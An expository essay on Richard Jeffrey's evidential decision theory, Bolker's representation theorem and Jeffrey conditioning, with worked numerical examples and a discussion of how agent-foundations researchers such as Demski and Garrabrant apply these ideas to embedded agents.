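# Richard Jeffrey's decision theory and radical probabilism in the theory of AI agents

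## Richard Jeffrey and his theory of decision

Richard C. Jeffrey (1926–2002) was an American philosopher of probability, belief and rational choice who spent most of his career at Princeton. Hájek (2004) recalls, in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, that Jeffrey told an audience he had had two good ideas in his life. One was the theory of choice in his first book, *The Logic of Decision* (1965), now called evidential decision theory. The other was a rule for revising beliefs on uncertain evidence, now called Jeffrey conditioning. Hájek would have added a third, the wider view that rational belief needs no foundation of certainties, which Jeffrey called radical probabilism.

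Some of his readers today work on the theory of AI agents. Agent foundations is the attempt to work out mathematically, on simplified models, what any agent would need to reason and choose well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made it a research programme in the 2010s. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has separate sections on world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and so cannot model it from outside. Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI and wrote the series *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant, has drawn on Jeffrey more than any other writer in this circle.

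Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, illustrates the difficulty with a toy case in which a computer program called the universe contains the agent as one function. The program is deterministic, so the agent will output exactly one action, and it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it output another. Much of decision theory starts from a chooser who stands apart from the world and acts on it, whereas Jeffrey started from a single collection of possible facts, some of them about what the chooser does. His approach leaves Soares's question open, but it is a more natural starting point for an agent that is part of the world.

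### Career and books

Jeffrey entered Boston University at sixteen, read Rudolf Carnap's *Philosophy and Logical Syntax*, and became what he called "a teenage logical positivist". After two years in the Navy, he took a master's degree at Chicago in 1952, working with Carnap. He then helped design digital computers at MIT, and in 1957 he finished a doctorate at Princeton under the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. According to Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, the logician Kurt Gödel invited him to the Institute for Advanced Study for 1963–64, where he completed *The Logic of Decision*. He taught at Princeton from 1974 to 1999. His other main books are *Formal Logic: Its Scope and Limits* (1967), *Computability and Logic* (1974, with George Boolos), the essays in *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992), and *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing* (2004), which he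 was finishing in his last days. *Computability and Logic* is on MIRI's reading list for newcomers.

In his first publication, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), a reply to the philosopher Richard Rudner, Jeffrey held that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses and need not accept or reject them. He also worked with Carnap on inductive logic, the project of saying how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and they co-edited the first volume of *Studies in Inductive Logic and Probability* (1971). In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Jeffrey traced his view of probability to his studies with Carnap and Hempel. Hájek points out that this view fits especially well with Carnap's principle that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions. Jeffrey was otherwise more permissive than Carnap. Following Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, he thought that the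 laws of probability restrict which opinions a person can hold together but leave open which opinions to hold.

### Credence, expected utility and conditioning

A credence is a person's probability for a proposition, read as a degree of belief. The 1956 paper illustrates the idea with the hypothesis that the ice on Lake Carnegie is thick enough to skate on. Someone who will give odds of at most 4:1 to anybody betting against this hypothesis believes it four times as strongly as its negation, so their credence in it is 0.8.

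Betting odds measure credence only roughly. Jeffrey compared them to a column of mercury, which indicates temperature reliably within a certain range and is useless outside it. A person of moderate means with a credence of 0.8 should be glad to stake $1 against $1 on the ice. They might sensibly refuse to stake $1,000 against $1,000, because losing that much would hurt more than winning it would help. So the theory needs a second quantity, utility, which measures how much the person values an outcome.

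The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an afternoon's skating is worth 1, a soaking −1, and staying on the bank 0, then trying the ice has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Staying on the bank has an expected utility of 0, so the rational choice is to try the ice.

Jeffrey's argument with Rudner depended on keeping these two quantities separate. Rudner reasoned that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so science involves value judgments. Suppose sampling shows that a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate bearings are equally likely to be sound. A manufacturer might ship the bearings but hold back the vaccine. Jeffrey agreed about the shipping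 but drew a different conclusion. The hypothesis that the vaccine contains no live virus is the same whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. How serious a mistake would be therefore depends on how the hypothesis is used, and a scientific law has so many uses that no single answer covers them all. The scientist can supply the probability, and each user can then combine it with what is at stake for them. Jeffrey thought Rudner's argument led here once one dropped the assumption that scientists accept hypotheses, but he did not find the position fully satisfactory.

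The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. Suppose the skater gives credence 0.60 to thick ice with somebody on it, 0.20 to thick ice with nobody on it, 0.05 to thin ice with somebody on it, and 0.15 to thin ice with nobody on it. The probability that the ice is thick given that somebody is on it is then 0.60 / 0.65, or about 0.92. If the skater becomes certain that somebody is on the ice, the standard Bayesian advice is to adopt 0.92 as the new credence in thick ice. Replacing one's old probabilities with those conditional on a proposition that has become certain is called conditioning. Jeffrey devised his own rule because he doubted that experience usually makes a proposition certain.

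### From Savage's three categories to one

When Jeffrey wrote *The Logic of Decision*, Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) was the leading account of choice under uncertainty, and it is still the best known in economics. Savage divided a decision problem into states, consequences and acts. States are features of the world outside the agent's control, such as rain. Consequences are the things the agent cares about, such as a miserable wet stroll. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. For example, going out without an umbrella assigns a comfortable stroll to dry weather and a miserable wet one to rain. Savage scored an act by multiplying the utility of its consequence in each state by the probability of that state, then adding up the results.

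The scheme neatly separates belief from desire, since the agent has beliefs about states and desires for consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a drawback. Savage's proof that such scores exist requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to consequences, including an "act" that yields a miserable wet stroll when there is no rain. Nobody could perform this act, and it is hard to see why a rational person should have a preference about it.

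A more practical trouble comes from the weights. Savage used the same probabilities for the states whichever act he was scoring, which makes sense only if the acts have no bearing on the states. Suppose a smoker takes "I live long" and "I die early" as the two states, and enjoys smoking enough that it adds 1 to the value of either. With invented numbers:

| | Live long | Die early |
|---|---|---|
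| Smoke | 11 | 1 |
| Quit | 10 | 0 |

With fixed weights, smoking scores exactly 1 higher whatever the probabilities are, and the calculation leaves out the damage to the smoker's lifespan. Savage's defenders can redraw the table, replacing lifespan with the body's underlying propensity to react to smoke, which smoking does not change. But to do this they must already know which states the smoker considers independent of the choice. That is a fact about the smoker's beliefs, and Savage had hoped to infer beliefs from preferences. This seems the more serious of the two objections, because it applies even to someone who is willing to consider impossible acts.

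Jeffrey replaced the three categories of states, acts and consequences with one, propositions. A proposition is a set of possible worlds. For example, the proposition that it rains tomorrow is the set of worlds in which it does. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. In his online chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey reaches this view through an example about money. Someone who prefers working for $1,000 to stealing it, even when the risk of ending up with nothing is the same, cares about more than the payoff. The remedy is to split each state in which the money arrives into one where it arrives by work and one where it arrives by theft. The description of the world then includes the person's own choices. Jeffrey called this a naturalistic view of the decision-maker.

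With everything in one space, he could define a single measure of value for all propositions:

des A = E(u | A)

Here u gives the utility of each possible world, and E(u | A) is its expectation calculated with probabilities conditional on A. The desirability of A is thus a measure of how good it would be to learn that A is true. It applies to things nobody can bring about, so that a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one. For an act A and any set of mutually exclusive, exhaustive states S, the definition gives

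des A = Σ P(S | A) × des(A and S)

The weights are now conditional on the act. If the smoker's probability of a long life is 0.6 given smoking and 0.8 given quitting, smoking scores 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1 = 7 and quitting scores 0.8 × 10 = 8. Quitting comes out ahead, and the table does not need to be redrawn. Joyce notes that the total is the same however one divides the states, and that the calculation does not use the idea of cause.

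Jeffrey's theory treats acts as ordinary propositions, so the agent has beliefs about which acts it will perform and views its own options somewhat as an onlooker would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as arguably a weakness, though perhaps a harmless one, for anyone who wants a decision model to capture the chooser's own point of view. For people who study embedded agency, this feature is a large part of the theory's appeal.

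### The averaging rule and "death before dishonor"

Desirabilities combine in a simple way. If A and B cannot both be true, then

des(A or B) = w × des A + (1 − w) × des B, where w = P(A | A or B)

This is because des A is the sum of the utilities of the worlds in A, each weighted by its probability, divided by the probability of A. If A and B do not overlap, combining them adds their sums and their probabilities, so the desirability of "A or B" is a weighted average of the desirabilities of A and B. It must therefore lie between the two, or equal both if they are the same. No piece of news can be better than the best way it might turn out to be true. Averaging is also the distinctive condition in the theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker that underlies Jeffrey's theory.

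Jeffrey called his subject a logic because one can use it to test forms of argument about preference, much as one tests arguments about truth. An argument is valid if its conclusion holds under every assignment of probabilities and utilities that makes its premises true. Jeffrey used the motto "death before dishonor" to refute the plausible argument that if you prefer A to B, you must prefer B's being false to A's being false. In his counterexample, A is the proposition that you are dead tomorrow, B is the proposition that you are dishonored today, and you mean to kill yourself if dishonored.

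| Case | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Dead and dishonored | .33 | 0 |
| Dead, not dishonored | .33 | 1 |
| Alive and dishonored | .01 | −100 |
| Alive, not dishonored | .33 | 10 |

Averaging the relevant rows gives all four values:

- des A (dead) = (.33 × 0 + .33 × 1) / .66 = 0.5
- des B (dishonored) = (.33 × 0 + .01 × −100) / .34 = −2.9
- des not-B (not dishonored) = (.33 × 1 + .33 × 10) / .66 = 5.5
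- des not-A (alive) = (.01 × −100 + .33 × 10) / .34 = 6.8

You prefer death to dishonor, with desirabilities of 0.5 and −2.9. But you would rather learn that you will be alive (6.8) than that you have kept your honor (5.5), so the argument fails. This is because, given your resolve, learning that you will be alive makes it 97 per cent likely that you have also kept your honor, whereas learning only that you have kept your honor leaves an even chance that you will be dead.

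The example works only because A and B have different probabilities. By the averaging rule, the values of A and not-A must average to the value of the whole table, 2.63, and so must the values of B and not-B. If A and B were equally probable, a higher value for A than for B would force a lower value for not-A than for not-B, and the argument would hold. Here A has probability .66 and B has .34, so A can have a higher value than B while not-A also has a higher value than not-B.

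The refutation works even if the numbers are not sensible, because it needs only one consistent assignment. Jeffrey treated consistency as a separate question from whether a person's particular beliefs and values are good. As Hájek puts it, decision theory is not meant to fault someone who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) turns the desirability ranking of propositions into a rule for choosing acts. It recommends the act with the highest desirability, whether or not that act causes the good outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) instead recommends the act that the agent expects to bring about the best results, ignoring what the act merely indicates. In Brian Skyrms's version of CDT, which Jeffrey liked best, the agent calculates the act's desirability under each hypothesis about what causes what, then averages these values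 using its credences in the hypotheses, without conditioning those credences on the act. For the smoker whose habit really does shorten life, both rules favor quitting. The rules differ in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

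## Preferences over propositions and agents that model themselves

Jeffrey's formula calculates desirability from credences and utilities. In papers of 1966 and 1967, Ethan Bolker instead started from an agent's preferences among propositions and found conditions under which some probability function and some desirability function together reproduce those preferences.

### Bolker's theorem

The preferences range over an algebra, a collection of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the disjunction ("A or B") of any two. Bolker required the algebra to be complete, meaning that it also contains the disjunction of any collection of mutually exclusive members, even an infinite one. He also required it to be atomless, so that every proposition except the contradiction divides into more specific ones. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome,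 1990) illustrates this with a refreshing swim with friends. The swim may or may not bring on cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. The division never ends, so no proposition in the algebra describes a complete possible world. Unlike Savage's consequences, which had a utility of their own, every proposition here has a value that depends on how likely its different versions are.

The agent must have a complete and transitive ranking of all propositions except the contradiction. The ranking must also satisfy three further axioms, two of which are Averaging and Continuity. Averaging restates Jeffrey's averaging rule in terms of preferences. If A and B exclude each other, "A or B" must rank strictly between them, or level with both if they tie. Continuity applies to any sequence of ever wider or ever narrower propositions that closes in on a proposition A. From some point on,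 every member of the sequence must rank below whatever the agent prefers to A and above whatever is worse than A.

The remaining axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose that A and B exclude each other and both have desirability 0, while C excludes both and has desirability 10 and probability .2. If A has probability .2, "A or C" has desirability 5. If B has probability .3, "B or C" has desirability 4. The two disjunctions are equally desirable exactly when A and B are equally probable, so an observer who knows only the agent's preferences can use C to test for equal probability. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for any third proposition that excludes A and B and differs from them in desirability.

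Broome found this axiom unsatisfactory, because the test makes sense only to someone who already accepts expected utility, which the axioms are supposed to establish. He added that one of Savage's postulates has the same fault. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk at a symposium in Jeffrey's honor, Bolker (1998) likened impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Completeness is also demanding, since nobody has a preference between every two propositions. Jeffrey answered that rational preferences need only be coherently extendible, meaning that it must be possible to fill in the gaps without violating any of the other requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow him on this.

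From preferences that satisfy the axioms, Bolker derived two measures, P and V. Both are additive, which means that if A and B exclude each other, the measure of "A or B" is the sum of the measures of A and B. P is a probability, while V can be negative. The desirability of A is U(A) = V(A)/P(A). No proposition in the ranking can have probability zero. Suppose B did, and A is a better proposition that excludes B. Then "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, but averaging requires it to be less desirable. Bolker therefore left propositions with probability zero out of the algebra.

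### Why preferences do not fix probability and utility separately

Bolker also proved that P and U are not the only pair that fits. The same preferences follow from

P′ = P(cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, which keeps the desirabilities in the same order. The quantity cU + d must be positive for every proposition, which keeps the probabilities positive. Finally, cU + d must equal 1 for the necessarily true proposition, so that its probability is still 1.

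Take two exclusive and exhaustive propositions, one good and one bad, and let a = 1, b = 0, c = .5 and d = 1:

| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | .5 | 1 | .75 | 2/3 |
| Bad | .5 | −1 | .25 | −2 |

Both descriptions assign the necessarily true proposition a desirability of 0 and rank the three propositions the same way. The second description also stays consistent when propositions are divided further. If the good proposition splits into equally likely parts worth 2 and 0, the new probabilities of the parts are .5 and .25 and their new desirabilities are 1 and 0, which give a probability-weighted average of 2/3, as required. The first description fits an agent who thinks good and bad equally likely, while the second fits a more optimistic agent to whom the bad outcome matters more. These two agents have the same preferences between propositions, so we can't tell them apart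 by those preferences.

Preferences do fix the ratio between the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions, because moving from P to P′ multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The ratio can change only when one proposition is more desirable than the other. Here the good and the bad are equally probable under P, but the good is three times as probable as the bad under P′.

The looseness arises because Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions, which keep their actual probabilities when they combine. Jeffrey regarded this as his theory's main advantage. In other theories, as Broome explains, the agent must rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event, including impossible gambles such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. An observer of Jeffrey's agent therefore has fewer preferences from which to infer what the agent believes.

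Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, noticed the same freedom in 2009. He concluded that an agent's prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, is part of its preferences, so nobody can fully solve the problem of choosing a prior without considering values. Demski's *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex* represents the result geometrically, an idea he credits to Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal component is its probability and whose vertical component is its probability times its desirability. The arrow's slope is then the desirability, and the arrows of mutually exclusive propositions add up. Demski calls the new transformation a rotation, because rotating all the arrows together changes their slopes but preserves the order of the slopes, as long as every arrow still points to the right.

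His example shows how far the redescription can go. A traveler can take a left or a right path in one of two possible worlds. In Left World the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World the right path leads to a pleasant village worth .5 and the left path to a swamp worth −.5. If the four combinations are equally likely, going left is worth .25 and going right −.25. Rotating the arrows by 30 degrees makes going left evidence against Left World, whose probability is now about 25 per cent given the left path and 69 per cent given the right. Left is still the better choice, because the golden city is now worth about 3.7. When a commenter asked how acts could become correlated with hidden facts, Demski agreed that this was peculiar but said it follows from the axioms.

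Nesov's conclusion holds for anyone who knows only an agent's preferences. Another commenter on Demski's post objected that conditions on beliefs alone can justify the laws of probability, with utility added afterwards. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, makes this objection precise by supplementing the preference ranking with a confidence ranking, which ranks propositions by how likely the agent finds them. If the confidence ranking satisfies axioms due to Bruno de Finetti and Cesáreo Villegas, and two conditions link it to the preferences, exactly one probability function fits both rankings.

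Joyce treats beliefs separately because constraints on preferences alone don't guarantee coherent beliefs. Unless an agent's preferences are unbounded, it can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms while being more confident in X than in Y and also more confident in not-X than in not-Y, which no probability function allows. It also seems wrong for beliefs to depend on desires in this way. Joyce remarks that a Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still think some events unlikely. His solution gives up on deriving the laws of probability from rational preference, as Savage, Ramsey and de Finetti had hoped to do. That seems acceptable, because the solution only requires the agent to have comparative beliefs, which most agents have anyway.

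Unbounded preferences would also make the probability unique. In the example above, a proposition with a desirability of −2 or less would rule out c = .5, because its new probability would be zero or negative. If desirabilities have no lower limit, every positive c is ruled out in this way, and if they have no upper limit, every negative c is too. That leaves only c = 0, which does not change P. Joyce thinks that rational agents should never have such preferences, citing the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble on ever larger prizes has infinite expected utility. Broome had pointed out ten years earlier that constructing this gamble requires assigning chosen probabilities to the prizes, which Jeffrey's theory does not allow. But Broome could not explain in intuitive terms what makes preferences unbounded.

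In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Bradley (2006) gets a unique probability by having the agent also rank conditional prospects, such as the trip to the seaside being cancelled if it rains. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, does not care whether p is true, and is indifferent between "A if p, B if not" and "B if p, A if not". Then p has probability one half, and Bradley uses such propositions to construct a scale of value. His proof needs strong assumptions about which prospects exist, and his even-chance propositions serve much the same purpose as the coin tosses that Jeffrey had avoided. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley, 2015) extends Jeffrey's framework to conditional attitudes and to agents with imprecise opinions or limited awareness of what might happen.

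### Valuing events without a utility function

Demski later wrote that, for him, much of the point of the rotation was that an agent can estimate the value of everything without having a utility function. He had already made the full argument in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), where he argues against a view he calls reductive utility. The view has three tenets. The agent's beliefs are about possible worlds, each of them more or less a complete physical configuration of the universe. Its preferences come from a utility function that assigns a number to each world. And this function is computable, so a program given a description of a world can compute its utility to any desired precision.

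The computability requirement rules out some simple preferences. A program that computes a utility function must return an approximate value after reading a finite part of the world's description. Suppose you get 10 units of utility for pressing a button on any day you like, and −10 if you never press it. A program can read a history day by day and return 10 when it finds a press. If the button is never pressed, the program can never return −10, because after any finite number of days a press could still come later.

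Demski instead evaluates events directly, as Bolker's axioms allow. The agent then doesn't need complete worlds, and it can have beliefs and desires about tables and chairs as directly as about quarks. In the button case, it needs only a probability that it will ever press, which it revises as the days pass. Suppose it starts with probability 1/4 of pressing on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. The expected utility is 0 at the start. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing is 1/3 and the expected utility is about −3.3, and after two days they are 1/5 and −6. Each of these values is easy to compute, unlike the utility of a whole history. Since pressing yields 10 at once, the agent presses immediately.

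Demski did not present this as a solution to the procrastination puzzle from which the button case comes. He would rather base the agent on logical induction, an algorithm for improving one's credences in mathematical and other statements, than on Bolker's axioms. He notes that where delay brings some real benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it would press it one day. He counts this as an alignment problem because people who built such a system might well object to what it did.

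A critical review printed under the post accepts that reductive utility has a problem with ontology, the set of things an agent uses to describe the world. If an agent's utility function applies to configurations of particles, the agent must somehow redefine it when its theory of physics changes. But the reviewer thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework only hints at a solution. The reviewer says a full solution would specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer also argues that the framework is unnecessary, because infra-Bayesian physicalism, which replaces ordinary expectations with a more cautious kind, addresses the same problem and keeps the utility function.

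The reviewer supports the objection about computability with a counterexample. Suppose a random computer program is chosen at the beginning of time, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. This process is easy to simulate, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary precision. In Demski's example, the agent had the probability of "never" from the start, so the rest of the calculation was simple.

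The counterexample shows that defining preferences over events instead of worlds does not generally make uncomputable preferences manageable. It does not affect the suggestion that beliefs and values can attach to events without any underlying complete worlds. Demski later said that the post had combined separate points into a false dichotomy for the sake of illustration, and that Jeffrey had reached most of its insights decades earlier.

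### Richness and austerity

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein's *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) defends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework without relying on computability. It proposes two requirements for modeling an agent that is part of the world. Richness requires the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself. Austerity requires the model to leave out whatever the agent regards as impossible. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework meets both requirements, while Savage's theory fails both because Savage's agent has no credences about its own acts and must rank acts that it knows to be impossible.

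An agent can also have preferences about its own desires. In "Preference Among Preferences" (1974), Jeffrey considered a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. His theory can represent this because the statement that someone has a certain preference is itself a proposition.

One commenter replied that Savage's categories are flexible enough to allow for richness, since a "state" need not be a state of the outside world. Another asked how austerity accounts for counterfactuals, which concern things the agent knows did not happen. The post's defenders reinterpreted some counterfactuals as lessons for the future. Someone who enters the room with less money and says "I should have entered the other room" may be learning which room to enter next time. They conceded that this reading does not work for every counterfactual.

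Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein also distinguish a framework, which represents an agent's beliefs and desires, from a decision rule, which picks an act. Jeffrey used his framework to state EDT, but it can also accommodate CDT. Joyce had shown that both rules evaluate an act on the supposition that the agent performs it. EDT supposes the act by conditioning on it as if it were news, while CDT considers what would happen if the agent performed it. So the case for richness and austerity supports Jeffrey's framework, but not EDT in particular.

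### Credences about one's own acts

Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have credences about the acts it is choosing between. Isaac Levi argued in 1991 that such probabilities have no sensible interpretation (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*). He worried, among other things, that an agent certain of its own rationality would be certain not to take any option it judged inferior. Those options would then no longer be open to it, and it would have nothing left to decide. Wolfgang Spohn likewise held that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. Betting odds cannot reveal them, since a person who stands to win enough from a bet that she will raise her hand will raise it.

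Jeffrey answered that these probabilities change during deliberation. An agent may begin unsure of what it will do. As it compares its options, the probability of the one it favors rises, and the decision brings that probability close to 1. The probabilities also don't settle the choice in advance. An act's desirability depends on what is likely given the act, so changing the act's probability from .1 to .9 does not by itself change its desirability. Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in separate 2002 papers, argue that such probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. Jeffrey's answer works while the agent is undecided, but Levi's worry applies again once the agent is certain of what it will do.

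If an act has probability zero, the formula for its desirability divides zero by zero and gives no value. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* discusses the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that reasons by proof can get into a similar difficulty. The agent is a program that knows its own code and can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the ten.

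Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the program finds a proof of S, it takes the five and gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the ten, and in standard logic a conditional is true when its "if" part is false. So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this, and by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. Given enough time, the program therefore proves S and takes the five, ending up with the smaller bill without making a logical error.

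Austerity does not help here, because an agent certain that it will take the five would drop the ten from its model. A common fix is to have the agent take each option with some small probability, so that every act has a desirability. But if the agent takes the ten only when its randomizer selects it, the agent learns what the ten is worth in those unusual cases, which may differ from its worth when chosen deliberately.

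*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, 2015) extends EDT in two ways to agents that alternate between acting and observing. The agent predicts its next observation by conditioning on its history and either its next act or its whole policy, meaning its plan for how to act after anything it might observe. The two predictions can differ when future acts provide further evidence. For instance, a policy of never smoking again may reveal much more about a person's constitution than a single day without cigarettes, so an agent that conditions on the policy can expect different things from that first day than one that conditions only on the day's act.

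## Updating on uncertain evidence and radical probabilism

Jeffrey doubted that experience usually makes a proposition certain. He gave the example of a day on Broadway when he and his wife met David Dinkins, the mayor of New York. They saw police, cameramen and a slight man with a moustache, who came over and shook hands. By the end they had no doubt who he was, but they could not have described their sensations precisely enough to condition on them. The things they could describe were open to doubt, since the people in uniform might have been actors.

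### Jeffrey conditioning

Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, explains Jeffrey's rule with a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. It looks red but might be green or blue, and you want to know whether it is your sock or your roommate's. With invented numbers:

| Color | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Credence that the sock is yours, given the color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | .3 | .7 | .8 |
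| Green | .3 | .2 | .5 |
| Blue | .4 | .1 | .1 |

The glimpse changes your opinion about the sock's color, but it gives you no reason to change your opinion about whose sock it is given each color, so the last column stays the same. Jeffrey called this condition rigidity.

Let P be your old credences, Q your new ones, and E₁, E₂ and so on a partition, meaning a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. By the laws of probability, your new credence in any proposition H is

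Q(H) = Σ Q(H | Eᵢ) × Q(Eᵢ)

Rigidity means that Q(H | Eᵢ) = P(H | Eᵢ), so

Q(H) = Σ P(H | Eᵢ) × Q(Eᵢ)

This is Jeffrey conditioning, or probability kinematics. Your credence that the sock is yours rises from .43 to .7 × .8 + .2 × .5 + .1 × .1 = .67. If better light made you certain that the cloth was red, the other two terms would be zero and your credence would be .8, your old credence conditional on red. Ordinary conditioning is therefore the special case in which one member of the partition reaches probability 1.

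In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), Jeffrey stressed that neither rule is always right. Suppose you also noticed a hole that you remember in your own sock. Your confidence that the sock is yours if it is red would then rise, so rigidity would fail and the formula would give the wrong answer. You could restore rigidity by dividing each color into "with a hole" and "without". With finitely many possibilities, a fine enough partition always works. But if the partition has to list every possibility, you must supply a new credence for each one, which Jeffrey described as starting over from scratch.

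Weisberg objects that Jeffrey's rule is nearly empty unless something determines the partition and the new credences. Jeffrey did not claim to say what determines them. He took the word "kinematics" from mechanics, where it covers how rigid rods and wheels transmit motion, leaving the forces aside. His rule likewise describes how a change in some credences carries over to the rest, without explaining what caused the change.

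Some evidence does not seem to fit Jeffrey's rule. In a problem due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, Private Judy Benjamin parachutes into a field with four equal quarters. Her base radios that it does not know whether she landed in the northern or southern half, but that if she is in the northern half, the odds are 3:1 that she is in its eastern quarter rather than its western one. She has learned a conditional probability, but she has not received new credences over a partition, which the rule requires. One answer is that she should condition on the fact that the base sent this message. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues instead that changes in conditional belief can be basic, and offers a separate rule for one kind of such change.

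### Why the order of updates can matter

The most common complaint about Jeffrey conditioning is that the result can depend on the order of the updates. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) illustrates this with two correlated propositions, A and B. At the start, the probability is 30 per cent that both are true, 30 per cent that neither is, 20 per cent that only A is, and 20 per cent that only B is.

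Suppose an experience raises the probability of B from 50 to 60 per cent. By rigidity, both cases in which B is true grow by a factor of 1.2, and the other two shrink by a factor of 0.8. Because A and B are correlated, this also raises A to 52 per cent. A second experience then raises A to 60 per cent. The table compares the result with the result of the opposite order, and with another method of updating:

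| Case | Start | B to 60%, then A to 60% | A to 60%, then B to 60% | Ratio of 3:2 for each, in either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| B only | 20 | 20.0 | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| A only | 20 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Neither | 30 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 |

The last column uses virtual evidence, an update specified only by likelihood ratios, where no proposition in the agent's model describes the evidence. A ratio of 3:2 for B means the experience was one and a half times as likely if B is true as if it is false. To update, you multiply the probabilities of the cases in which B is true by 3 and the others by 2, then rescale them to total 100 per cent. Doing the same for A gives the last column. The order of the two updates makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

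The comparison also explains why the middle columns disagree. Raising a proposition from 50 to 60 per cent takes evidence with a ratio of 3:2, but raising it from 52 to 60 per cent takes only about 1.38:1. The first order therefore represents stronger evidence for B than for A, and the second the reverse. Marc Lange made this point in 2000 in defense of Jeffrey's rule. If your credence that a raven is black goes from .5 to .1 and then to .9, the second look must have been far more striking than the first. Going from .5 to .9 and then to .1 requires different experiences, so nobody should expect the same result.

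Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, traces the idea to letters that Carnap wrote to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. Carnap pointed out that a new credence reflects all of a person's evidence, so it cannot by itself measure what the latest experience contributed. In 1978 Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's formula in terms of the ratio of new odds to old odds, and showed that if these ratios are held fixed, two updates give the same result in either order. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that if the new credences are held fixed instead, the order is irrelevant if and only if neither update changes the probabilities that the other sets. In Demski's example, the update on B moves the probability of A from 50 to 52 per cent, so the order matters.

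Jeffrey at first proposed using the ratio of new to old probabilities. This can fail because a probability above one half cannot double, whereas odds can double from any starting point. Wagner reports that Jeffrey found a remedy but never discussed the mistake in print.

Field treated his ratios as the effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating the same stimulus would then push a credence toward 1. Ten identical glimpses at 3:2 would raise a credence of .5 to about .98, although you learn almost nothing from the later ones. Wagner instead takes the ratio to measure what you learn, so a glimpse from which you learn nothing has a ratio of 1:1. But then the experience alone does not determine the ratio. If you find out that the candle has a red glass shade, the same reddish appearance is weaker evidence that the cloth is red. Weisberg concludes that no version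 of Jeffrey conditioning can both ignore the order of experiences and let background beliefs affect what each experience supports.

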